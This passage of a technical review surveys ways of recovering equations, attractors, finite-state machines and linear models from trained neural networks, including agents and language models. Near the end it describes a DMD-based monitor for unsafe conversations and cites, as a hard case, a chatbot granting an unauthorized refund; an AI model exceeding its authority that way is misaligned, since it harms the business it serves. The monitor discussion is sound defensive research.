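where a dot marks a rate of change. The first part is the familiar reconstruction loss. The parts with λ₂ and λ₁ measure how well the sparse equations predict the rate of change, in the compressed coordinates and in the original ones. Without the λ₁ part, the encoder could reduce the prediction error simply by shrinking all its coordinates towards zero. The last part adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

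This partly solves the rotation problem, because training favors coordinates with a short equation among those that reconstruct the state equally well. It does not make the coordinates unique or name them. The user still has to choose the library, the number of coordinates and the three weights.

Wolf and colleagues added actions to the method, using one autoencoder for the state and another for the actions, and controlled two simulated fluid flows with it. Zolman and colleagues used a simpler linear compression for their pinball and airfoil tasks, because a polynomial library grows quickly with the number of variables. The compressed coordinates in both studies describe the environment, and neither group looked for equations in the agent's own activations.

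In principle the same loss applies to a recurrent policy, with the hidden state as x and the observations as inputs, but the case for sparsity is weaker. SINDy assumes short equations because the laws of most physical systems have few terms. A trained network's dynamics come from training, and its hidden state might follow a law with two variables but hundreds of terms. A successful fit would be informative, but a failed one would not rule out low-dimensional dynamics.

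### The wrong law from accurate predictions

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned the law that governs them. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

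The network outputs positions, not forces, so Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the correct gravitational force and collected its force predictions for other orbits. They then used *symbolic regression* to find a formula for the predicted force in terms of the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. Symbolic regression searches over whole formulas instead of adding up terms from a fixed library. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

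They repeated this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out the distance and stays between 0.54 and 1 whatever the mass is. Another contained the unexplained constant 8569.2. As a control, they trained an "oracle" model that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law for all five samples, so the regression could find the law when the predictions followed it.

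Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so a single sample would have given one law with no sign that it was arbitrary. Repeating the extraction on fresh samples is therefore an easy way to test any equation taken from an agent. Vafa and colleagues also cite Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network in 2023 after building his laws of motion into its architecture.

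The experiment does not reveal how the transformer predicted orbits. The formulas describe its force predictions after further training, and orbits can be predicted without forces, as Kepler did with ellipses decades before Newton. A related test with the board game Othello suggests that networks keep what their original task needs. When Vafa and colleagues further trained a network to output the whole board, the board it predicted was often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal next moves. An agent might likewise represent only the parts of a situation that affect its actions. A specification about the other parts would then have no counterpart in its hidden state.

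Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the design choices behind the failure. The original transformer divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learns a separate vector for each bin, so neighboring positions start out unrelated. In the released network, a weighted sum of the entries in these vectors recovered the true coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet per orbit and a fixed sun, and made three changes:

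- They used continuous coordinates instead of bins.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network more robust to its own errors when it generated a long orbit.
- They cut the number of past positions available to the network from 100 to 2.

They measured the effect with *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of activations, each fitted to match a known quantity. They probed many places in the network and reported the best R² for each quantity.

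| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The first two changes improved the predictions, but precise force variables appeared only with the third. Two successive positions give the planet's position and approximate velocity, which are its state variables. A network that sees only these two positions has no long track to fit an ellipse to. The networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing a model by prediction error would have meant choosing one further from Newton's law.

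The probe results need some caution. Even the variables that a network supposedly does not compute reach an R² of about 0.9, so a score of that size means little by itself. And for short time steps Δt, the acceleration is approximately

(r(t+Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t−Δt)) / Δt²

This is a weighted sum of three successive positions. A linear probe could recover the components of the force from any activations that contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, even if the network does not compute a force as an intermediate step. Recovering the strength of the force is better evidence that the network computes one, because the strength is not a weighted sum of positions. Only an intervention in the running network could show that it uses either quantity.

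Liu and colleagues did not extract an equation, and they describe automatically extracting simple laws from such networks as an unsolved problem. They note that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. Newton's and Kepler's work provides the candidates for planetary motion, but researchers have to guess the variables in a trained agent's memory before they can test them with a probe or a sparse regression.

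## Attractors and finite-state machines in recurrent policies

A network that has to store information for many steps must have hidden states that barely change by themselves. Researchers can use attractor analysis to search for these states without first guessing which variables they represent.

### Where the memory stands still

Write F(h) for the hidden state that follows h when the observation stays constant, usually at zero. The search minimizes

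q(h) = ‖h − F(h)‖² / N

over h, where N is the number of hidden units and the network's weights stay frozen. At a *fixed point*, q is zero and the memory does not move. Researchers start the search from many hidden states that the network visited during its task, because a fixed point far from all of these may have no effect on behavior. Many searches end at slow points, where q is tiny but not zero. In a task that lasts 200 steps, a slow point can store information about as well as a true fixed point.

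The next step is to linearize. Near a fixed point, a small deviation d becomes approximately Jd one step later, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at that point. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the deviation changes by a factor of |λ| per step. Its time constant is

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

which, for a shrinking deviation, is the number of steps it takes to fall to 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.99 therefore means a memory of about 100 steps, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 means a memory of less than two. A fixed point is stable if all its eigenvalues have a size below 1. If some are larger than 1 and others smaller, it is a saddle, which attracts the memory from some directions and repels it in others. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses the same classification for networks that process text.

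For example, a network with a single unit and the rule h′ = tanh(2h) has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The slope of the rule is 2 at zero, so small deviations from zero roughly double at each step. At the other two points the slope is 0.17, so small deviations almost vanish within two steps. Like the earlier system dx/dt = x − x³, this network can store one bit.

The method had its clearest success in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), in which Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸, where a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step. These points lay along a single curve. The slowest-decaying pattern of activity at these points had a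 time constant of around 1,000 words, while the average review had 175 words. The next two patterns had time constants of around 100 words, and almost all the others decayed much faster.

Position along the curve works as a running score. Words like "delicious" push the memory towards one end and words like "mediocre" towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it. In the linearized network, a word x leaves the lasting change

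r (ℓ · Bx)

where B is the matrix of partial derivatives with respect to the input, and r and ℓ are the right and left eigenvectors of the slowest pattern. The number ℓ · Bx measures how far the word moves the score, and r points along the curve. All four architectures and all three collections of reviews gave similar results.

Naiman and Azencot's regression on film reviews also found slow patterns that respond to positive and negative words. The fixed-point method derives the score's law of motion from the network's update rule, without fitting recorded states, but the law is accurate only near the curve. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured a small error on test reviews, which does not bound the error on every possible review. Their networks' task was also easier than an agent's, because the network's conclusions do not affect the next word of a review.

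Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, applied the method to agents that searched for a reward in a room of 15 by 15 cells and sensed only the eight cells around them. They first trained the 512-unit memory on random walks. Some networks learned mainly to track the agent's position, and others mainly to store which wall it had touched last. Reinforcement learning then changed only the output weights. In a typical position network, the slow points formed four smooth sheets, one for each wall, and the agent's location varied continuously along each sheet. In a typical wall network, they formed four separate points. A network without the random-walk training had no slow points.

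These attractors also affected performance. Position networks did better when obstacles blocked the way, and wall networks did better when the room changed size. The result is encouraging for recovering named state variables, although these were easy to name because Xu and Barak had trained the networks to hold exactly these quantities.

The way an agent learns can affect which attractors it ends up with. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025), networks with 250 units had to judge one of two noisy signals, and a cue indicated which one. Kononov and colleagues trained some networks with reinforcement learning (PPO) and others with supervised learning, all to 95% accuracy, then held the signals constant for much longer than in a normal trial. The supervised networks nearly always settled at a fixed point. The reinforcement-learning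 networks often settled into a lasting oscillation, especially when the evidence was weak, though they stored their final decision in two fixed points. Starting from larger random weights made oscillations much more common under reinforcement learning but had little effect under supervised learning.

Kononov and colleagues think the oscillations help the network weigh ambiguous evidence, but they did not test this by disrupting the oscillations. They also extended the signals beyond the normal length, so a network may not reach its oscillation during a real trial. The difference may also be specific to these tasks and algorithms. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) compares training in which the network's outputs affect its later inputs with training in which they do not. Learning can proceed very differently in the two cases and still converge to the same solution.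 Even so, Kononov and colleagues' finding suggests that a surrogate trained by supervised imitation of an agent could match the agent's accuracy but have different attractors.

### Cycles and repeated episodes

An agent's observations keep changing as it acts, so a fixed-point search with a frozen input can miss what its memory does in use. Li and colleagues found limit cycles in agents as they acted. These agents solved random 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only the 3-by-3 area around them, or played Procgen's arcade-style games, which have randomly generated levels. Some learned with PPO and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score best. Their memory was a plain recurrent network, a GRU (which has gates that control what it keeps) or the more recent Mamba architecture. Each agent attempted the same maze or level several times,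 returning to the start after each attempt but keeping its hidden state.

To test whether the cycles were stable, Li and colleagues ran two copies of an agent, one with a tiny disturbance, and measured the distance δ between them. They averaged ln(δ(t+1)/δ(t)) over 1,000 steps. A negative average means the copies come back together. The average was mostly negative for trained agents and positive for networks with random weights. In Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies and fish move on their own, disturbed agents sometimes took much longer to return to a regular pattern.

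The average can be negative even when the rhythm comes from the observations rather than the network. Take a one-number memory with the rule h′ = 0.9h + o, where the observation o is 1 at the start of every four-step episode and 0 otherwise. From any starting value, h settles into the cycle 2.91, 2.62, 2.36, 2.12. Two copies with different starting values get 10% closer at every step, so the average is ln 0.9, or about −0.11. Yet this memory involves no learning, and h decays to zero once the episodes stop. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a repeating input drives the memory into a single repeating orbit if the memory stays in a region where every update brings hidden states closer together by at least a fixed factor.

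They therefore tested how much the repetition alone could explain. They took the observations from one cycle of a trained agent and fed them repeatedly to copies of its network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Most copies settled into repeating orbits, but on most of these orbits the network chose different actions from those in the recording. In the real environment, different actions would have led to different observations, and the orbit would not have lasted. Only a few tight clusters of orbits produced the recorded actions, and networks with random weights had no such clusters.

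The memory thus seems to cycle because episodes repeat, and training explains why some cycles produce the actions that keep them going. Li and colleagues studied only episodic tasks, so their results don't show whether an agent that runs continuously would form cycles.

The cycles carry information that the agent uses. Similar routes through a maze had cycles that lay close together. Li and colleagues copied a hidden state from an agent that had settled on a good route into an agent starting the same maze, and the typical time to reach steady behavior fell from about 250 steps to about 50. This benefit remained when they kept only the directions in the hidden state that correlated best with the route, and it disappeared when they scrambled only those directions. But at least ten directions correlated strongly with the route, so the memory did not reduce to two or three variables.

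The most useful finding for a proof would be that updates bring hidden states closer together throughout a whole region. Li and colleagues checked for this at 50 points along one cycle and left the observations out of their calculation.

### Turning a memory into a table

If a memory holds a few separate items, like the four walls in Xu and Barak's experiment, a table can describe it completely. The table lists a finite number of memory states, each with its action and the state that follows each observation. Computer scientists call this a Moore machine, a type of finite-state controller.

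*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) extracts a finite-state machine with a *quantized bottleneck*, a small network that passes the policy's memory through a layer with only a few possible values.

1. **Encode.** Run the trained policy and record its hidden states and the features it computes from each observation. Train one autoencoder on the hidden states and another on the features.
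2. **Discretize.** Round every number in the middle layer of each autoencoder to −1, 0 or 1. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the training, so the training procedure ignores the rounding when it computes slopes.
3. **Retrain.** Insert both autoencoders into the policy, and adjust the combined network until its action probabilities match the original's.
4. **Tabulate.** Run the new network, and list every discrete state, observation, next state and action that occurs.
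5. **Minimize.** Merge states that a smaller machine can treat as one without contradicting the list.

A layer of 64 such numbers has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but a policy visits very few of them (about 380 in Pong).

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on problems with known answers, including seven simple rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. It recovered the smallest possible machine for six of the rules, but not with every layer size. For the rule that both digits must occur an even number of times, a layer of 16 numbers gave the correct 4 states, while a layer of 8 gave 115 states and 96% accuracy.

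They then extracted machines from agents that played six Atari games. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of layer sizes.

| Game | Score of original network | Score of extracted machine | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
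| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The losses in the last two games came from rare situations. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the discrete version never did. Its autoencoders were trained on few examples of that moment and reconstructed it badly. The average reconstruction error, like an averaged residual, is a poor way to detect such a failure.

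The small machines seemed to explain how the agents played. In Pong, the observation alone determined the next state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy did not use its memory. In Freeway and Bowling, the machine's behavior did not depend on the screen.

Three years later, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the last step, minimization, had made the machines misleading. Minimization preserves the recorded behavior but ignores what the states mean, and in Pong it had merged states from quite different moments of play. The algorithm can merge any two states whose recorded entries do not conflict, which is easy because the tables are mostly empty. One of their Pong machines had 383 states and 369 observation symbols, so its table has 141,327 cells, and the recorded games fill only a small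 fraction of them.

The merged machine then has to act in situations for which the original table had no entry. In Lunar Lander, where conditions vary from run to run, merging reduced the number of states from 1,389 to 19 and the score from 205 to 147. The small machine matched the large one on the recordings but not in new runs.

Danesh and colleagues instead kept the states separate and looked for decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. They removed branches one at a time and kept each removal that did not noticeably lower the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without any loss in score. The Pong agent had one decision point in some versions, and it depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Without it, the agent played a fixed sequence of moves and still won 21 to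 0.

One analysis found that the Pong policy needs only the screen, while the other found that it doesn't need the screen. The recordings fit both explanations because the Atari games in these experiments repeat exactly and nearly every moment has its own screen, so the screen and a count of steps carry the same information. More recordings of the same kind could not distinguish between the two explanations. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to Atari games, different episodes mostly produced different states, and the machines became too large to interpret.

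The results for the simpler control tasks are more convincing because those tasks vary from run to run. The machine for CartPole shrank from 7 states to 4 and kept its perfect score. It mainly alternates between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right, switching to the right when the pole's velocity passes a positive threshold, and a person can check that this makes sense. Acrobot's machine shrank from 42 states to 4 with a small loss in performance. Lunar Lander's machine still had 1,321 states and 230 decision points after the same procedure.

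One can also extract a machine by feeding the network chosen sequences and building the smallest table that matches its outputs, without looking inside the network. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends this approach to transformers. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) compared quantization with querying on 3,600 recurrent networks that had learned formal languages. It found that quantization gave more accurate and more consistent machines, even when the networks were only partly trained.

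### Model checking the extracted controller

An exact proof is possible if both the controller and the environment are finite. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) presents a complete loop from training to proof and back to training. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an environment as a finite list of states, the probability of each next state for every action, and the observation the agent receives in each state. The agent does not see the state itself.

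The loop starts with a recurrent policy and a temporal-logic property that must hold with a minimum probability, such as "avoid every obstacle until you reach the target". Carr and colleagues insert a quantized bottleneck into the policy, run it in the model, and tabulate a controller whose memory states are called nodes. In node n, with observation O(s), the controller chooses action a with probability α(a | n, O(s)) and then moves to a new node.

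They then combine the controller with the environment. Each state of the combined system is a pair (s, n) of an environment state and a memory node. The probability of moving to (s′, n′) is

Σₐ α(a | n, O(s)) · P(s′ | s, a)

where the sum covers the actions after which the controller moves from n to n′. No choices remain open, so the result is a Markov chain. The model checker PRISM can now compute the probability V(s, n) of satisfying the property from each pair. In the obstacle example, V is 1 at the target and 0 at an obstacle, and elsewhere it is the average of V over the next pairs, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one linear equation per pair. The answer covers every possible run, including runs that nobody has simulated.

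If the probability is too low, the checker returns the critical pairs, where the controller goes wrong. Carr and colleagues then measure how random the controller's actions are at those pairs, on a scale from 0 (always the same action) to 1 (all actions equally likely). A high value suggests that the network was trained on too little relevant data. They generate more by starting from the critical states and running a policy that has access to the full state and satisfies the property. A low value suggests that the controller follows a definite but wrong rule, so they extract it again with more memory nodes.

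In the worked example, an agent must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9, but three states look identical to it. A one-node controller always moves up, and the checker finds that it reaches the goal with probability 1/3. The controller's actions at the critical pairs are deterministic, so the procedure adds a node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

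Carr and colleagues ran ten rounds of retraining on each of their benchmarks, which were all movement tasks on a grid.

| Task | Environment states | Memory nodes | Quantity checked | Value in the largest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 to 38 | 2 to 5 | Expected cost of reaching the goal | 23.0 |
| Grid | 9 to 625 | 3 to 16 | Expected cost of reaching the goal | 35.3 |
| Navigation | 256 to 160,000 | 8 or 9 | Probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle | 0.98 |

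The largest case has at most 1.44 million pairs and took a little over two hours. PRISM's POMDP solver, which looks for a good policy directly, ran out of memory on a Navigation task with 625 states. Carr and colleagues report results within 2% of the optimum, but in the 23-state maze and the 25-state grid, the cost was about 10% and 9% higher than that of a conventional solver.

The proof covers the extracted controller in the finite model of the environment. It does not cover the recurrent network. Extending it to the network would require a bound on how far their action probabilities differ after any possible history, and Carr and colleagues do not derive one. The Breakout agent that never pressed the fire button shows how a controller can differ from its network in a rare but important situation. Deploying the controller itself, as with the polynomial policies of Zolman and colleagues,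 avoids the problem, and the guarantee then depends only on the model of the environment. (Verifying the recurrent network directly would also avoid it, but Carr and colleagues note that the cost of such methods grows exponentially with the number of variables.)

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to larger environments in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They identified three faults in quantized bottlenecks. First, the number of possible nodes grows exponentially with the size of the layer, as in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024), which forms its nodes from all combinations of the rounded values. Second, the memory cannot update at random. Third, training is biased because it ignores the rounding. They instead trained a second network to imitate the policy's actions, with a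 memory that selects from a fixed number of nodes.

With only three nodes, these controllers performed nearly as well as the original networks in environments of 4,800 to 520,000 states. In the largest, which involves a drone, the controller's verified probability of success was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for a leading conventional solver. The original network scored 0.61, but that is an estimate from at least 512 simulated runs, because nobody can compute the exact value for a memory with infinitely many states.

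Three nodes may therefore be enough to perform the task, but this reveals little about what the network stores in memory, because the method treats the network as a black box and copies only its actions. The method also worked less well when one policy had to handle a whole family of environments. In one family, the gap between the network and its controller widened as the network improved. The gap closed when Hudák and colleagues replaced the imitator's discrete memory with a continuous one, so the limit on memory had caused the gap.

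It is easier to match a recurrent network exactly to a finite-state machine when the network is designed for it. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid. The hidden state follows h(t) = A[x(t)] h(t−1), with a separate matrix A for each symbol x. In one version, each column of A contains the probabilities of the next states, so setting the largest entry in each column to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a finite-state machine. The training data showed an expert program's observations and actions but not its internal states. Controllers trained on additions of numbers with up to three digits correctly added 5,000-digit numbers in tests. Papazov and colleagues proved that the extracted machines match the expert program on inputs of any length for addition, multiplication and the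 simulation of arbitrary computer programs.

For the neural controllers, the same proof needs additional assumptions about stability, which Papazov and colleagues support with experiments. Stability matters because small errors can accumulate. If the correct next state has a probability of 0.999 at every step and nothing corrects the error, the correct state has only half of the total weight after about 700 steps, and the network may soon choose a wrong action. The extracted machine avoids this drift because it rounds the probability to 1 at every step.

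## Linear models of a language model's hidden states

A transformer does not carry one memory vector from step to step as a recurrent policy does, so researchers have instead applied DMD to its hidden states either from layer to layer or, within a single layer, from token to token.

In the layer-wise version, the data are the residual-stream vectors h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on that a prompt produces at successive layers. DMD fits a single matrix A, with h(ℓ+1) ≈ A h(ℓ), to all layers and prompts together. Because each layer transforms the vectors differently, A is a compromise between the layers, and its eigenvalues may not describe any of them. Suppose that odd layers double a feature and even layers halve it, so that its value runs 1, 2, 1, 2. The feature returns to its starting value after every second layer, but the best single multiplier is 0.8, which implies that it shrinks by a fifth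 per layer and almost vanishes after 36 layers.

The token-wise version is h(t+1) ≈ A h(t), where h(t) is the chosen layer's vector at token t. Like Naiman and Azencot's fits to recurrent networks, this equation leaves out the incoming word. After "the battery is", a review may continue with "excellent" or "dead", but A predicts the same next vector either way.

### One matrix for 36 layers

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) applied the layer-wise version to seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For prompts, they used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They examined Qwen2.5-3B most closely. Its vectors have 2,048 entries and pass through 36 layers, so the 100 questions in each subject give 3,600 transitions. For each subject they fitted a matrix of rank 100, which keeps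 100 directions and drops the rest.

The length of the prediction error averaged 0.184 times the length of the true vector over all layers and subjects, but it varied greatly with depth.

| Step | Variance explained | Implied relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 | 102% |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 | 81% |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 | 72% |
| Each step from layer 3 to 33 | About 0.99 | About 10% |
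| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 | 52% |

Kayal and Dashti define variance explained as 1 minus the squared relative error, so a score of 0.99 still leaves a relative error of 10%. Their score compares a prediction with a vector of zeros, which is typically easier to beat than the average of the data used in the usual R². At the first step, the fitted matrix does slightly worse than the vector of zeros. The first three steps and the last one account for nearly half of the total error. The other six models also fitted well in the middle and badly at both ends.

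Kayal and Dashti conclude that the transformer is nearly linear inside and strongly nonlinear at its boundaries. The claim about the boundaries does not follow from the fit. A single matrix for all layers is bound to fit the thirty or so similar steps in the middle, and it would fail at the first layer even if that layer were perfectly linear but had a different matrix. Fitting the first layer separately would settle the question. Kayal and Dashti suggest using separate matrices for blocks of layers as future work.

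### How much of the fit is continuity

Each layer adds something to the vector it receives, so consecutive vectors are similar whatever the layer computes. On five of the subjects, Kayal and Dashti compared their matrix with the prediction that nothing changes. The matrix had an error of 0.190, and the no-change prediction had an error of 0.245. The no-change error equals the size of the change, so the matrix leaves an error about 78% as large as the change it is supposed to explain. Some of this error may come from the limit of 100 directions rather than from nonlinearity. Still, "nearly linear" mostly describes the part of the vector that a layer passes on unchanged. Kayal and Dashti report the no-change error only as an average over layers, so we can't tell how much the matrix improves on the no-change prediction in the middle layers, where the matrix fits best.

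Each prediction also starts from the true vector at the previous layer, so errors cannot build up. Kayal and Dashti did not measure the error over the whole depth. If each of thirty steps added an independent error of 10%, and later layers neither amplified nor reduced it, the total error would be about 55%. If the errors all pointed the same way, it would be 300%. A prediction that started from the token embedding would be wrong by more than 100% after one layer.

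They also tested whether a nonlinear lift would improve the fit, as the Koopman approach suggests it might. They used kernel DMD, a form of extended DMD whose dictionary here consists of smooth bumps centred on the recorded states. The best version had an error of 0.64, more than three times that of the plain matrix, and the worst 11.83. They take this as support for the linear model. But the worst result came from the widest bumps, which are close to simple polynomials over the range of the data and so should approximate a linear map fairly well. An error sixty times that of the plain matrix probably reflects numerical problems with this dictionary, so it gives little evidence about whether a better one would help.

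Without a useful lift, the method is a regression of each layer's vector on the one before, which is what Shalizi suspected of DMD in general. Koopman theory adds little to it, because the theory describes a system that applies one law repeatedly, while a transformer applies 36 different laws once each. The eigenvalues of the compromise matrix therefore have no clear meaning as rates of growth or decay in the network. Kayal and Dashti also did not use residuals to check the eigenvalues individually.

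### Fingerprints of topics

Kayal and Dashti mainly use the modes of the fitted matrix, not its eigenvalues. For each subject, they take the 50 modes that contribute most to the recorded vectors and call the span of these modes the subject's *fingerprint*. They compare two fingerprints by the angles between them.

In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject's closest match by fingerprint was in the same broad category (such as humanities or STEM) 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. The fingerprints were also reproducible. Kayal and Dashti split each subject's questions into two halves and fitted a fingerprint to each half. A fingerprint's closest match among the 57 from the other halves was its own subject's 97% of the time. Across the seven models, the rate of category matches ranged from 63% to 74%, and the rate of same-subject matches between halves ranged from 93% to 100%.

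Less obviously, econometrics, computer security and college computer science all had machine learning among their three nearest subjects. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model applies a shared kind of quantitative reasoning to these subjects, but they did not alter any of these directions in the running network to see whether its answers changed. They also did not compare the fingerprints with static descriptions, such as the average hidden vector for each subject, which they acknowledge might separate the subjects equally well. Because each layer changes the hidden vector so little, I expect the strongest modes to lie largely along directions in which the vectors are already large.

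The fingerprints are also unlikely to give a description with only a few variables. With one mode, the overlap with subjects of similar meaning was close to chance, and it took about ten modes to reach most of the final accuracy. A fingerprint also has to be computed from a collection of prompts, because one prompt supplies only 36 transitions, too few to determine 50 modes. An agent therefore has no fingerprint at a given moment for a rule to refer to.

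### Replacing layers with linear maps

A more demanding test is to replace part of a network with a linear map and measure how well the network still works. Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024), in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, replaced the nonlinear middle layers of trained classifiers with a matrix from extended DMD. They found that the accuracy remained sufficient, even after they deleted many of the matrix's entries.

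In *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) replaced one layer at a time with a linear operation in two small networks. One network sorted points in a yin-yang pattern into three classes, and the other recognized handwritten digits from MNIST. The method needed delay coordinates and ten inserted layers. In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) instead trained an encoder, a matrix and a decoder to predict the second-to-last layer's output directly from the first layer's output.

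| Task | Replacement | Original accuracy | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin-yang | One layer | 98.4% | 75.8%, 91.3% or 97.3%, depending on the layer |
| Digits | One layer | 97.2% | 92.0%, 94.8% or 95.8%, depending on the layer |
| Yin-yang | All middle layers, with an autoencoder | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Digits | All middle layers, with an autoencoder | 99.0% | 98.5% |

The autoencoder lost only half a percentage point, but its encoder and decoder are nonlinear networks that can perform much of the computation. It also enlarges the state, from 10 numbers to 20 for the yin-yang task and from 784 to 800 for the digits. Its training uses only the two end layers, so its intermediate steps need not match the real ones.

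Aswani and Jabari then edited the matrix to remove the model's ability to classify a chosen digit. Accuracy on the digit 4 fell from 98.3% to zero because the edited matrix mapped the 4s to the region for 9s. On the yin-yang task, where the classes form looser clusters, accuracy on the targeted classes was still 63% to 85% after the same procedure. The edits changed only the surrogate, so the original layers would still classify 4s correctly.

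For larger networks, *TOAST* (Cannistraci, 2026) replaced whole blocks of pretrained vision transformers with linear maps or with the identity function, which returns its input. Accuracy held up and in some cases improved. If a block can be replaced by the identity without loss, a good linear fit shows that the block is redundant. Finding such redundancy helps reduce the compute needed to run a network, but it does not explain what the network computes. None of these experiments replaced layers in a language-model agent.

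### From token to token

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, use token-wise DMD to find the words that led a language model to classify a text as it did. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to detect sentiment, hate speech and fake news.

1. Choose one layer and record the output of its feed-forward part, the component that processes each token separately, at every token of the text.
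2. Subtract the vector that the same instructions produce without any text.
3. Fit a matrix from each token's vector to the next, and keep its five strongest modes.
4. Score each token by how far the change in the vector at that token points along these modes.

The method fits a new matrix to each text. The texts had 15 to 100 tokens, and the vectors have thousands of entries. With so few transitions in so many dimensions, an exact fit is almost guaranteed, even if the tokens are in random order, so the method has to be judged by the words it selects.

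Joshi and colleagues compared these words with rankings by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which agreed moderately well with those of two human annotators. The most informative comparison is with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation and ignores the order of the tokens. Across twelve combinations of model and type of text, the share of GPT-4.1's words that DMD recovered ranged from 2 percentage points below the share for principal components to 7 points above it. This comparison favors DMD because Joshi and colleagues reported the best of four DMD variants for each combination.

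Joshi and colleagues also hid the highest-ranked words and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. This is a better test because it depends on the classifier itself, not on another model's output. In nine comparisons with principal components and a gradient-based method, DMD caused the largest fall only twice and the smallest four times, although they write that it always came first or second. Token order seems to add little.

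In *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026) use DMD to detect unsafe conversations. They use a separate embedding model to turn each token into a vector, then add nonlinear functions of these vectors as a lift. They fit four matrices, one each for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses. They classify a new conversation as unsafe if the matrices fitted to unsafe text predict its sequence of vectors sufficiently better than those fitted to safe text.

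The best version of the method scored 77.0% on Aegis, a collection of labelled conversations, while a language model fine-tuned for the task scored 86.8%. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. The method requires labels because it fits separate matrices to safe and unsafe examples, although Akrout and colleagues stress that it needs no task-specific training.

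They included the prompts to catch exchanges in which each side looks harmless alone, such as a customer asking about a missing parcel and a chatbot granting an unauthorized refund. But the score adds the squared prediction errors for the prompt to those for the response, so an exchange will score as safe if both parts resemble safe text, unless the embedding of the response already reflects the prompt. The method might make a useful monitor, but it describes how one model represents text that another has written, so it cannot recover the internal state of the agent that wrote the text.

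### The nearest thing to a named variable

None of these methods has discovered a variable that could appear in a specification. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) come closest in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, but they chose the variable in advance. They collected prompts with and without some property, such as toxicity, and averaged the last token's vector for each group at every layer. The difference between the two averages at layer ℓ gives a direction v(ℓ), and a vector's position along it serves as a toxicity score.

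They then studied how a small push along this direction travels through the layers of GPT-2. For a given prompt, they linearized each layer around the vector that the prompt produces there:

δ(ℓ+1) ≈ A(ℓ) [δ(ℓ) + v(ℓ) u(ℓ)]

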